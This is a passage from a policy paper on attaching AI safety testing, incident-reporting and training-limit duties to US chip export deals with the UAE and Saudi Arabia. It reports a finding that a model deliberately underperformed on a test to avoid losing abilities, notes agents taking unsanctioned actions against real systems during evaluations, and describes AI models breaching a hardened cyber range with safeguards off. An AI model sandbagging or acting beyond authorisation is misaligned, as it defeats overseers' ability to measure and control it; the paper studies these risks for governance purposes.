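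BIS also set conditions that go well beyond preventing misuse. Applicants must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to US customers. BIS justified these terms by the need to maintain US leadership in AI. If BIS may attach conditions about supply to American customers, it can hardly argue that it lacks the power to attach one about biological weapons.

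The legal method is also worth copying. BIS offered more favorable review to applicants that agreed to chip testing, rather than ordering it, and continued to presume refusal for the rest. It could adopt a similar policy for Saudi Arabia, favorably reviewing license applications for large clusters if the operator certified that developers on the site would test their models and report incidents.

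### Section 744.24 and remote access

The November 2026 rule, which added section 744.24 to the EAR, comes closest to the control that a safety obligation would need. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes that in 2014 BIS confirmed its earlier view that selling cloud computing was not an export. The new rule narrows that position. BIS still does not treat the rental itself as an export, but it regulates the chips according to what their owner will do with them.

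The trigger is knowledge that a data center, wherever it is, will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in China or another covered country. As Morrison Foerster explains, the operator has to add up the computing power of sites networked to work as one, so splitting a cluster between buildings doesn't avoid the threshold. Exporters also can't rely on the EAR's usual exemption for foreign products with only a small amount of American content.

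The control continues after delivery. An operator that bought chips for permitted customers needs a license if it later wants to rent a large number of them to a Chinese company, because the EAR define a transfer within a country to include a change in an item's end use. That definition is valuable for a safety condition because starting a huge training run also changes what the chips are doing. A court might still doubt that a data center "transfers" its chips when it accepts a new customer. Morrison Foerster called some of BIS's assertions about the legality of past rentals contestable, so a challenge to this part of the rule is possible.

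The threshold, about 760 H100s, is small for frontier AI. At 40 percent efficiency, that many chips would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. They could repeat the estimated training of MBZUAI's K2-V2 in a little over six months, but would need about ten years for a run of 10²⁶ operations. BIS set the threshold low because it wanted to restrict Chinese access to computing generally. A safety control aimed at frontier training would need a much higher threshold, and could exempt most customers.

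The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) nevertheless gave model training as one of its reasons for the restrictions, writing that they would make it harder for companies from countries of concern to use American chips "to train advanced SI models". Besides weapons of mass destruction, it mentioned cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, because it did not think they posed the same threat. That exemption is a helpful precedent because it requires operators to distinguish between kinds of AI workload inside a data center.

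To turn the rule into a safety control, BIS would have to change which customers it covers. The Abu Dhabi start-up in the earlier example rented 50,000 chips, more than 60 times the threshold if they were H100s, but the rule would not cover it because it came from a friendly country. A safety version would cover customers from every country if they rented enough computing power for frontier training. BIS could waive the license if the customer gave notice and agreed to test its model. The November rule's exemption for American companies in Malaysia and elsewhere already uses reporting in this way.

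Drafters should also consider what somebody has to know before the control applies. The EAR already restrict exports when the exporter knows that an item will help produce biological weapons. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so an exporter can't avoid the restriction by deliberately ignoring evidence. In the start-up's case, nobody had tested the model, so there was no evidence to ignore. A control triggered by knowledge of a dangerous capability would give developers a reason not to test their models. Basing the control on how much computing a customer has rented would avoid this problem, because the operator always knows that figure.

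Interested parties can comment on the November rule until January 19, 2027. BIS may well revise section 744.24 after that and could add a notice requirement for large training runs at the same time.

### What BIS loses when no license is needed

When Core42 buys advanced chips under the July 2026 rule, the exporter does not apply for a license. The exporter therefore makes no statement of end use for BIS to rely on, passes no conditions to Core42, and holds no license that BIS could revoke. The same is true when Microsoft, Amazon and the other American companies on the list buy chips under the rule.

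According to the Federal Register, approval under the July rule does not override BIS's end-use and end-user controls in Part 744 of the EAR. These include Section 744.24, so it applies to G42, Core42 and the American companies in the UAE. A safety end-use control in Part 744 would apply to them too.

However, BIS can weaken Part 744 for a favored country, because some of the part's controls depend on country groups. When BIS moved the UAE out of the group for missile concerns, certain restrictions on missile-related uses there ended. A safety control should apply wherever the data center is, as section 744.24 does. Otherwise, a later change in a country's status could end the control without any discussion of AI safety.

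BIS could also attach conditions to approved status itself. ECRA allows conditions on "other authorizations" as well as licenses. In the July rule, BIS repeatedly called the approvals authorizations and said the Secretary of Commerce would decide the scope of each one. That makes it hard to argue that BIS may approve a company but not attach terms. To impose safety terms, BIS would have to add them when it approved or renewed an entry, or amend the rule.

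Expiry dates make it easier for BIS to add conditions for the Emirati companies than for the American ones. The approvals of G42 and Core42 expire in April 2027 unless BIS acts, while those of the eight American companies have no expiry date. A safety term added only at renewal would bind G42 but would not cover most of the computing planned for the campus. To cover that computing too, BIS would have to amend the American companies' entries as well or use an end-use control.

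ECRA also lets BIS notify an individual company that a particular export requires a license. For example, BIS could tell Nvidia that further shipments to one campus needed licenses because of an unexplained training run. This would let BIS regain leverage quickly in an emergency, but it would be a poor routine tool because neither operators nor their customers would know the requirements in advance.

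### Comparing the routes

The table sets out the main ways to create a binding duty.

| Route | Whom it could reach | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| License condition | Buyers that need a license, and their customers through contracts | A BIS licensing decision | Misses listed UAE recipients |
| Condition of approved status | G42, Core42 and American companies on the UAE list | Terms at approval or renewal, or an amended rule | American approvals do not expire |
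| End-use control | Anyone using covered chips, in any country BIS chooses | A BIS rule, with notice to Congress | Needs a firm link to ECRA's purposes; easy to repeal |
| New statute | Whomever Congress names, including developers at home | Passage by Congress and the president's signature | Slow and politically uncertain |
| Treaty | The partner state, and companies through its national law | Two-thirds of the US Senate and the partner's consent | Slowest; may need further legislation to bind companies |

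For Saudi Arabia, a license condition is the obvious choice because BIS can add one to Humain's next approval. In the UAE, a duty that covers every large developer on the campus would require an end-use control. BIS could use the renewal for G42 and Core42 to obtain more detailed promises, such as a named contact for incident reports.

Neither measure would require Congress to act, but both would need the support of an administration that has ruled out mandatory licensing of new AI models at home. That policy leaves BIS's statutory powers intact, but it makes a notice requirement much more likely than a rule requiring developers to get a license before training.

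### Bills in Congress

A statute could settle the doubts about ECRA's purposes and would be harder for a later administration to discard. The bill most relevant to data centers is the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend ECRA's controls beyond the export of controlled items to their remote use. The House passed it in January 2026. It had apparently not become law by November, since Wiley's account of the legal background mentions no new statute between BIS's cloud computing opinions and section 744.24.

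The Act would make section 744.24 legally more secure, because BIS would no longer have to treat a change of customer as a transfer of chips. It would do the same for a safety obligation, because BIS could regulate the start-up's use of rented chips directly. BIS would still need to show that the rule served one of ECRA's purposes.

Three other chip bills in this Congress, as introduced, would not require anyone to test a model. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of exported chips, which would help detect diversion. The GAIN AI Act would give American buyers priority over buyers in countries of concern, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review certain chip sales to adversaries.

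A safety amendment could be added to any of them. Congress passed ECRA as part of the 2018 defense authorization act, and it often finishes that annual bill in December, so the text and status of these bills can change quickly at this time of year. The most useful amendment would be short. It could add to section 4811 the purpose of preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI models, whether by misuse or accident, and authorize BIS to require notices, test results and incident reports from users of exported chips. That would close the gap concerning loss of control, which BIS cannot easily close by itself.

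### Treaties and executive agreements

A treaty could cover conduct that chip controls miss. The UAE could promise to regulate every frontier developer under its jurisdiction, including one that used Chinese chips or trained its models abroad, as MBZUAI might. But the treaty would bind the UAE as a state, so it would still have to impose the duty on MBZUAI through its own law. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate would have to consent, and Congress might also have to legislate before the treaty could bind American companies.

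An executive agreement, which the president can make without a Senate vote, is more realistic for a chip deal. It could fit on one page. The UAE would promise to require notices and incident reports from developers on its territory, and the United States would promise to make large chip exports conditional on those duties. BIS could then cite the American promise as an international commitment under section 4811 when it issued the end-use control.

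## Writing a duty to test models and report incidents

Drafters could have an incident-reporting duty ready sooner than a testing duty because it takes less technical skill to operate. It would also be useful before anyone trains a frontier model in the Gulf. For a testing duty, drafters have to decide which models and dangers it covers, who runs the tests, and what the developer must do after a bad result. Both duties need a public body that can understand what companies send it. The UAE has a national laboratory that checks AI systems for security flaws, but neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has shown publicly that it can measure whether a model would help somebody build a weapon.

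### How a dangerous-capability test runs

An evaluator starts with a specific harm, such as a break-in at a company, and builds a task that simulates it. The model is given tools and a goal, and the evaluator counts how often it succeeds over many attempts. The evaluator then has to judge how far success in the simulation would carry over to the real world.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a demanding example of model testing on December 1, 2026. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network for practicing attacks) that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Earlier AISI ranges contained a deliberate weakness for the model to find. AISI carefully designed Zero Energy without one to see whether a model could find its own way in.

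Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that monitors machines for attacks. The model starts on an attacker's computer with a connection to the network but no login. The evaluators tell it only its goal, which is to obtain the scrambled password that Windows stores for the research section's main administrator account. This would give the model control of the Windows machines in that section.

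| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Progress has been quick. No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

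At the median price, twelve runs cost about $2,000, but AISI and its partners spent five months designing, building and securing the range. The best models solved it on their first attempt, so if a chip deal named Zero Energy as its test, it would already be too easy to rank the strongest models. Drafters should name the danger and let evaluators choose the best current test for it.

The result also has limits, most of which AISI reported. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the runs do not show what an ordinary customer could get them to do. No security staff were defending the network. One Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Most real companies also rely on cloud services, which the range did not include. But better tools, a bigger budget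 or a human guide might have made the models more dangerous, and AISI did not measure how much they would help a human attacker.

A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, another outside evaluation, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, although the same model beat AISI's hardened network in every completed run. Both findings can be correct because the targets and conditions differed. On Irregular's network attack simulations, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 94 percent, a much smaller gap than on Zero Energy. Officials who saw only the results of Irregular's easier test would have concluded that the new model was slightly better than the old one.

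### Choosing the models and the dangers

A deal has to state its own threshold because the UAE's rules don't contain one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers rules in the UAE and 19 other jurisdictions as of July 2026, but not Saudi Arabia. Only the European Union and South Korea used a measurable trigger, such as training compute, to define which models their rules covered. The UAE uses written descriptions instead, so a developer can't be sure whether its model is covered.

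The obvious threshold is 10²⁶ operations, which American developers already know from state law. A lower threshold of 10²⁵ would make sense for models whose weights the developer plans to publish, because publishing them is irreversible. MBZUAI's next flagship model could reach that lower threshold. The count should include reinforcement learning and the compute that went into any model the developer started from. Otherwise, a company could download a strong Chinese model, train it further and stay under the limit.

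Cyberattack is the easiest danger to test for, since a computer can check whether the model broke into the target system. Biological and chemical weapons are harder because trials that compare novices with and without the model need volunteers, specialists and several weeks. The questions can be hazardous, so the two governments should limit who sees them. Official rules rarely include these trials. Schwab and colleagues found them in only two documents, the EU's code of practice and AISI's description of its own methods.

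Tests for loss of control examine whether a model resists shutdown, deceives its operators or acts outside its instructions. The UAE's advisory AI ethics principles already say that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people, and Schwab and colleagues found that Emirati documents contained nearly three-quarters of the loss-of-control prohibitions in their sample. The greater difficulty may be on the American side, because US export control law does not clearly cover accidents. This part of the testing duty should therefore rest on a promise in the agreement itself.

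### Who tests, when, and with what access

Most governments that call for testing let developers test their own models. Of the 136 evaluation provisions that Schwab and colleagues counted, 90 involved self-assessment and only 30 allowed for an independent third party. Even the EU's binding duty does not require an outside evaluator. Self-testing is cheap, and developers know their models best, but they can also choose tests they expect to go well. An outside evaluator should therefore choose some of the tests. CAISI could do this at first, or a private evaluator could if it met the independence rules BIS wrote for chip-testing laboratories. If a developer has already given CAISI access to a model in the United States, those results should count under the deal.

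Testing only before public release misses earlier risks, because by then the developer's staff may have been using the model for weeks and a thief could have copied it. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. A deal could similarly require a short check before internal use and the full tests before release.

Outside evaluators also need enough time. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. Twelve runs of median length would take almost eight days in sequence, so AISI must have run several at once. A trial with human volunteers cannot be shortened that way. Thirty days would be a reasonable minimum, and American companies already have reason to plan for up to 30 days of early government access.

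Evaluators also need a version of the model without its safeguards to measure what it can do, because safeguard tests measure how reliably it refuses. In OpenAI's tests of prompts designed to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so roughly one request in twelve still got through Astra's safeguards. Officials need both kinds of result for a model that stays on its developer's servers. For an open-weight model, the capability result matters far more because users can remove the refusals. An Emirati developer would not have to send its weights to Washington for these tests, since evaluators can work over a secure connection.

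### After a bad result

Many official testing schemes do not specify what happens if a model does badly. Schwab and colleagues found that most provisions naming a safety test set no threshold for failure. Of the eleven jurisdictions in their study with an evaluation body, only the EU had given that body the power to act on its findings.

OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber capability is a good starting point for a threshold. It covers a model that can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet that threshold.

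OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra anyway, with safeguards. A deal that banned the release of any model with that rating would therefore hold G42 to a stricter standard than OpenAI. A fairer rule for a model offered only as a service would require the developer to inform both governments, tighten security around the weights and show that its safeguards work. A ban on publishing the weights is easier to defend, because people who download them can remove those safeguards.

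### Defining an incident

Schwab and colleagues break a reporting duty into four parts: a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Only three of the 27 reporting provisions they found had both a deadline and a consequence. The UAE had no provision for reporting serious AI incidents, though the study left out national security rules.

The trigger needs the most care. Schwab and colleagues counted only duties that apply once serious harm has happened, following a definition from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. For a chip deal that is too late. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates national reporting systems partly on whether they cover near misses and precursors of major risks. A definition for the Gulf could cover these events:

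- Somebody steals the weights of a covered model or gains unauthorized access to them.
- A covered model gives substantial help with a serious cyberattack or an attempt to make a biological or chemical weapon.
- A covered model escapes its operator's control or takes a serious action that nobody authorized.
- One of these events nearly happens.

"Substantial help" should mean that the attacker relied on the model's work. If the definition required proof that the attack would have failed without the model, companies could argue about it for months before reporting anything.

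The definition of an incident should also cover events during testing, because an exemption for tests would exclude some of the most informative incidents so far. Schwab and colleagues report that AISI recorded 19 events in ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that rogue agents had broken into real companies weeks before the White House finished its voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August.

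Negotiators could send AI incidents through existing channels for reporting cyberattacks or data breaches, which saves setting up a new office, but they would also need to expand the list of incidents that must be reported. Under the existing rules, nobody would have to report a model that helps someone make a pathogen, because it causes no data breach or service outage. Israel expanded its rules in this way for financial crime. It kept its existing channel for suspicious transactions but told banks and others to report suspicions involving generative AI or deepfakes. The UAE could do the same with its cyber channel.

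### Who reports, to whom, and how fast

A developer that serves its own model can usually see what users ask the model, while the operator knows which customers rent chips and how many each one rents. The simplest arrangement is for the operator to file the report and to require developers, by contract, to alert it immediately. Which company should sign up to the duty is a separate question.

The operator should send the same report to both governments at the same time, so that neither can delay the other. In the UAE, the natural recipient is the Cyber Security Council, the national cybersecurity authority. In Washington, BIS has the legal power to demand the report and CAISI has the expertise to understand it, so reports sent to a single Commerce Department address should reach both.

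The reporting deadline should run from when a company has reason to believe an incident has occurred, not from when it finishes investigating. New York's deadlines of 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger, would work. A company will know little that early. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes how the European Commission allows for this by asking for a likely cause at first and the definitive one in the final report. The paper also suggests that details such as the number of users harmed may be better left for later. A first report from Abu Dhabi could cover only the model, what it did, when the company found out, whether the danger continues, and whom to call.

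Companies will report incidents more readily if they don't lose access to chips for doing so. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to confidential reporting in other fields and to American aviation, where people who report safety problems get limited immunity from enforcement. Under a chip deal, promptly reporting an incident should not by itself count against an operator's license or approved status, though concealing one should. The governments should also promise in writing not to publish company secrets or pass them to competitors.

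### An intrusion traced to Abu Dhabi

Suppose a developer trains a covered model in an Abu Dhabi data center and sells access to it from there. A criminal group opens accounts under false names and uses the model to break into the control systems of a water company in Ohio. On Monday morning, the water company's security contractor sends the developer records suggesting that the model was used in the attack.

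The developer finds matching conversations, suspends the accounts and calls the operator that afternoon. It has reason to believe the attackers relied on the model but does not yet know how much. The 24-hour deadline applies because the water supply could be at risk, so the operator files its first report with both governments by Tuesday morning.

The Cyber Security Council orders the companies to preserve their records and looks for other victims in the UAE. In Washington, CAISI passes the warning to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, which helps the water company and alerts other utilities. CAISI then repeats its own tests to find out why the safeguards failed. BIS has a role only if somebody broke a condition.

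Two weeks later, the operator sends a fuller account. The attackers had split the job into harmless-looking requests and used the model for most of the work of finding a way in. CAISI can now add that method to its tests and warn other developers about it, which justifies the paperwork even though the intrusion is over.

The chain would break if the developer had published the weights. The attackers could run the model on their own computers, so the developer would have no conversations to find and the operator would have no accounts to suspend. The evidence would probably surface first in Ohio, so the duty to share should apply to both governments. Washington would have to tell Abu Dhabi when American investigators link an attack to a model trained in the UAE.

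### How the duties could fail

A developer can comply with a testing duty and still reveal very little by running many tests and reporting only the favorable results. To prevent this, the agreement should require the developer to list every dangerous-capability test it ran on the model, including those it abandoned, and let the evaluator repeat any of them.

A model may also deliberately score below its ability. In 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes did this on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead to the removal of some of its abilities. A model that can tell when it is being tested might hide a more dangerous skill in the same way. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, read the model's reasoning, and train it briefly on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps. These methods require deeper access than an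 ordinary customer has, and none is foolproof.

Secrecy is the most likely obstacle to reporting. The UAE's armed forces may receive advanced chips without a license, and a government would want to keep an incident on a military system quiet. Washington might also withhold a report if an intrusion exposed an intelligence operation. A complete exemption for state secrets would allow either government to hide the most serious cases. A better option would be a classified channel in which officials could remove the names of targets and agencies but would have to report which model was involved, what it did and whether the danger continues.

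A report may also reach an office where nobody can interpret it. The UAE might then have to rely on CAISI to explain what an Emirati model can do, which a government that values its technological independence would find hard to accept.

### What the Gulf states can test today

The UAE's main facility is its National AI Test and Validation Lab. Open Innovation AI (2026), an Emirati software company, announced the lab in May with the Cyber Security Council and Cisco. The council governs the lab, which is already operating. It serves government bodies, critical industries and UAE-based developers that want to show their products meet national requirements before going to market. Systems that pass receive a national certification mark.

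The lab checks whether attackers can manipulate an AI system, whether the system leaks data, whether its weights are intact, and what risks arise when an AI agent uses tools. Most of these checks protect an AI system and its owner from attack. The announcement lists no test of whether a model could break into a hardened network or help make a pathogen. The lab aims to analyze tens of thousands of agents a year, which suggests brief automated checks. By comparison, a single GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy typically took 15 hours.

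The council may not be a neutral judge, either. In September it launched a specialized cybersecurity model with Open Innovation AI, according to Al Bayan's *إطلاق نموذج ذكاء اصطناعي متقدم للأمن السيبراني خلال «جيسيك»* (2026). The two organizations now build models and help run the national laboratory that certifies them. An outside evaluator should test the cybersecurity model if it meets the deal's threshold.

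There is some expertise elsewhere in the country. The Abu Dhabi lab LibrAI worked with MBZUAI on a public safety ranking of 26 models, based on 57 datasets, according to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi-based LibrAI creates LLM leaderboard for AI safety*. G42 has published a framework with capability thresholds and external oversight, Aletihad reported in *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025). The government sets minimum security requirements for adopting AI in *The National Cyber Security Policy for Artificial Intelligence*. But the bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped do not include a dedicated AI safety institute in the UAE. *A Strategic AI Safety Imperative* (2025), a policy brief from the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai, called for one.

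Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, SDAIA, is an obvious counterpart for CAISI but has less of a record in testing. In July 2026 it adopted a national risk framework that applies to public and private organizations that develop, operate or use AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority adopted National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* classifies the framework as a testing requirement, but the law firm Gowling WLG says it sets no performance benchmarks or model-testing rules. A separate draft policy does contain a testing requirement, and SDAIA closed its consultation on it in May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation*. SDAIA also helped prepare the International AI Safety Report for the second year running, as Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Participates in Drafting the International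 AI Safety Report 2026* noted, so its staff have at least worked with the research.

Both countries could learn to run cyber tests fairly soon. AISI publishes free evaluation tools, including Inspect, that other governments already use. Staff exchanges like those in the British technology deal would also help. Biological testing would take longer because it needs scarce specialists and tight control over dangerous information.

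### A minimal clause and a demanding one

A minimal clause could ask for little more than American developers already do:

> Before releasing a model trained on the exported chips with more than 10²⁶ operations, or publishing the weights of one trained with more than 10²⁵, the developer shall test whether it can help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. At least 14 days before release, the developer shall send both governments the results and a list of every such test it ran. The operator shall tell both governments within 72 hours of having reason to believe that somebody has stolen the weights or that the model has substantially helped a serious attack. Both governments shall keep company secrets confidential. The developer decides whether to release the model.

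A demanding version would keep those thresholds and add outside testing, near misses and a power to stop release:

> The developer shall also test for loss of control, starting before its own staff use the model. An evaluator approved by both governments shall have 30 days' access to the model before release, with its safeguards off. If the evaluator finds that the model could carry out a novel attack on a hardened network or substantially help someone make a mass-casualty weapon, the developer shall not publish the weights. It may offer the model as a service only after the evaluator confirms that the safeguards work. The operator shall also report near misses and serious unauthorized actions by the model, including during tests, and shall do so within 24 hours if lives are at risk. Neither government may cite secrecy as a reason to withhold the model's identity, what it did, or whether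 the danger continues.

The minimal clause could go into the renewal of G42's and Core42's approvals in April 2027. It would require almost nothing of the two companies at first, since no known Gulf model reaches either threshold. The demanding clause goes further than any American law, so the UAE could fairly refuse it. It also wouldn't work until both governments agreed on an evaluator. The governments could sign the minimal clause now and begin joint training for Emirati testers, then negotiate the stronger terms when a Gulf developer starts planning a run above 10²⁶ operations.

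## Writing a limit on training

A limit on training is the strictest frontier safety obligation a deal could contain, because it can stop a developer from building the model it wants, while testing and reporting duties cannot. The most familiar version is a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations on the training of one model, and most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 would have stayed within it. A sounder clause would require testing once training passes a set amount of computation, and would use the test results to decide whether the developer must stop.

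### Four forms of limit

A ceiling on computation bars anyone from training a single model with more than a stated number of operations. A developer can estimate how many operations a model will need from its size and the amount of training data, so it knows before it starts whether the training is allowed.

A cap on chips limits the hardware a site may hold. Inspectors can count chips more easily than operations, but a cap slows everything at the site, including commercial services that nobody wants to restrict. BIS's November threshold of 12 million TPP resembles a cap, although it applies only to computing for customers from China and other covered countries.

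A deal could also ban training at a site while allowing inference, which means running finished models, but the drafter would have to define which jobs count as training. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a milder version for AI companies, which would log every job by type and limit the share of computing that goes into improving capabilities. In the paper's illustration, that share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent, while 51 percent goes to serving customers. Companies would have a reason to relabel their work, so *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) favors counting some harmless research as capabilities work over missing research that speeds up progress. A Gulf deal could apply the same principle by treating any large job that changes a model's weights as training.

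Under a permission requirement, a developer needs the consent of one or both governments to train above a threshold. Officials can judge each case, but they can also veto a commercial product, so the clause should set a deadline for their decision. The requirement closely resembles the mandatory licensing that Executive Order 14409 rules out at home.

### How quickly chips reach a ceiling

The time a training run takes to reach a ceiling is:

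T = C / (N × p × u)

C is the number of operations, N the number of chips, p the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, and u the share of that peak the job achieves. BIS approved the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s for G42. Assume that each can perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and that the job achieves 40 percent of that. For a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations:

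T = 10²⁶ / (35,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 2.9 million seconds, or 33 days

The table applies the same assumptions to other cases. The two larger chip counts come from the unconfirmed press reports of 500,000 chips a year for the UAE, a fifth of them for G42.

| Chips in one job | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 3.3 days | 33 days | 11 months |
| 100,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
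| 500,000 | 6 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days |

The last row is a theoretical limit. Based on Just Security's estimate of power use, 500,000 of these chips would need about 1.4 gigawatts, more than is planned for the whole Stargate UAE cluster. A training run that large would also use its chips less efficiently, but even at half the assumed efficiency, it would reach 10²⁶ operations in under five days.

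Chips of this generation also work roughly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, which would cut the 33 days to about 17. The number of operations stays the same, so a clause should count every operation equally, whatever its format.

These short times make the European rule's two-week deadline for notice too slow for a Gulf deal. With 35,000 chips, a developer could reach 10²⁵ operations over a long weekend, so a Gulf clause should require notice before the run begins.

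The formula also shows that a cap on chips cannot replace a ceiling on training operations. To keep a developer from completing 10²⁶ operations within a year, the cap would have to be about 3,200 chips, less than a tenth of the number BIS has already approved for G42. A cap high enough to allow a commercial data center would only delay a large training run.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed this on December 4, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A Gulf developer could therefore obey a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations and still use as much computation as Anthropic did for those models. To get the same result, it would also need Anthropic's methods,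 data and staff, which a ceiling on computation does not restrict.

In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum user called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, and noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as initial training. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan was describing most of the models, and that the strongest, such as Fable, probably used more. Nesov supposed that the first version of Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods developed since then are about three times as efficient. In that case, a developer would still need about 10²⁶ operations to match it today. These are informed guesses, but if they are right, the ceiling would be level with one of the best models of 2026, with no margin for further progress.

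A testing duty that starts at 10²⁶ has the same flaw. Testing costs a developer far less than abandoning a model, so drafters can reasonably start the duty at 10²⁵, even for models whose weights stay private.

### How a fixed ceiling loses force

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast this happens by combining the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. It first compares models of different sizes within the same family, which share a training recipe, to estimate how much capability extra computation adds. It then attributes the remaining improvement in later frontier models to better algorithms. Its central estimate is that the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

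Algorithmic progress used to be slower. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computation needed to match one well-known image classifier halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019.

The table shows how much computation a developer would need in later years to match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. Ho and colleagues estimated the fourfold and twentyfold rates from two families of Meta's Llama models.

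| Rate of improvement | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold every 16 months | 6 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Fourfold a year | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Sixfold a year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²³ |
| Twentyfold a year | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 1 × 10²² |

At the sixfold rate, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by half in less than five months. In about 20 months, a training run the size of K2-V2's, estimated at 5 × 10²⁴ operations, could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations now.

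The true rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues gave a range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, and they assumed that better algorithms help small runs as much as large ones. That assumption may be wrong, because many innovations do little in small runs and much more in large ones, as Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* If it is wrong, smaller developers would catch up more slowly than the table suggests. They also have to learn the new methods, which the leading companies don't always publish.

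Ho and colleagues also estimated that frontier models would still improve by about 0.3 points a year on their scale if computation were held constant, compared with 0.55 points a year recently. A permanent ceiling would therefore allow more than half the usual pace of progress. The length of task a model can complete would still triple every year, by their conversion from capability to task length.

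The obvious remedy is to lower the ceiling regularly. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that an agency review at least once a year which developers are covered. The California Department of Technology must make recurring recommendations on the state's definitions so that they continue to describe developers at the frontier, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. But at a sixfold annual rate, a figure reviewed once a year would be six times too high by the next review. Reviewing it every six months would leave it about two and a half times too high.

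Lowering the figure would also restrict developers whose methods are poor and whose models are harmless, because the limit applies to everyone who uses that much computation. After two years at the sixfold rate, the limit would be below the estimated size of K2-V2. The UAE could hardly agree in advance to a schedule that would forbid a university from repeating work it had already published.

### Post-training, distillation and heavy inference

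A limit that counts only pretraining, the first stage, when a model learns from huge amounts of text, would miss much of what makes recent models capable. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterward, the model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts its weights to favor the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to this kind of training.

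The same problem affects a limit based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea in his reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but listed drawbacks. Three of Anthropic's Sonnet models had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, Radar Digital reported. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with o3's 149. Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers toward heavier reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

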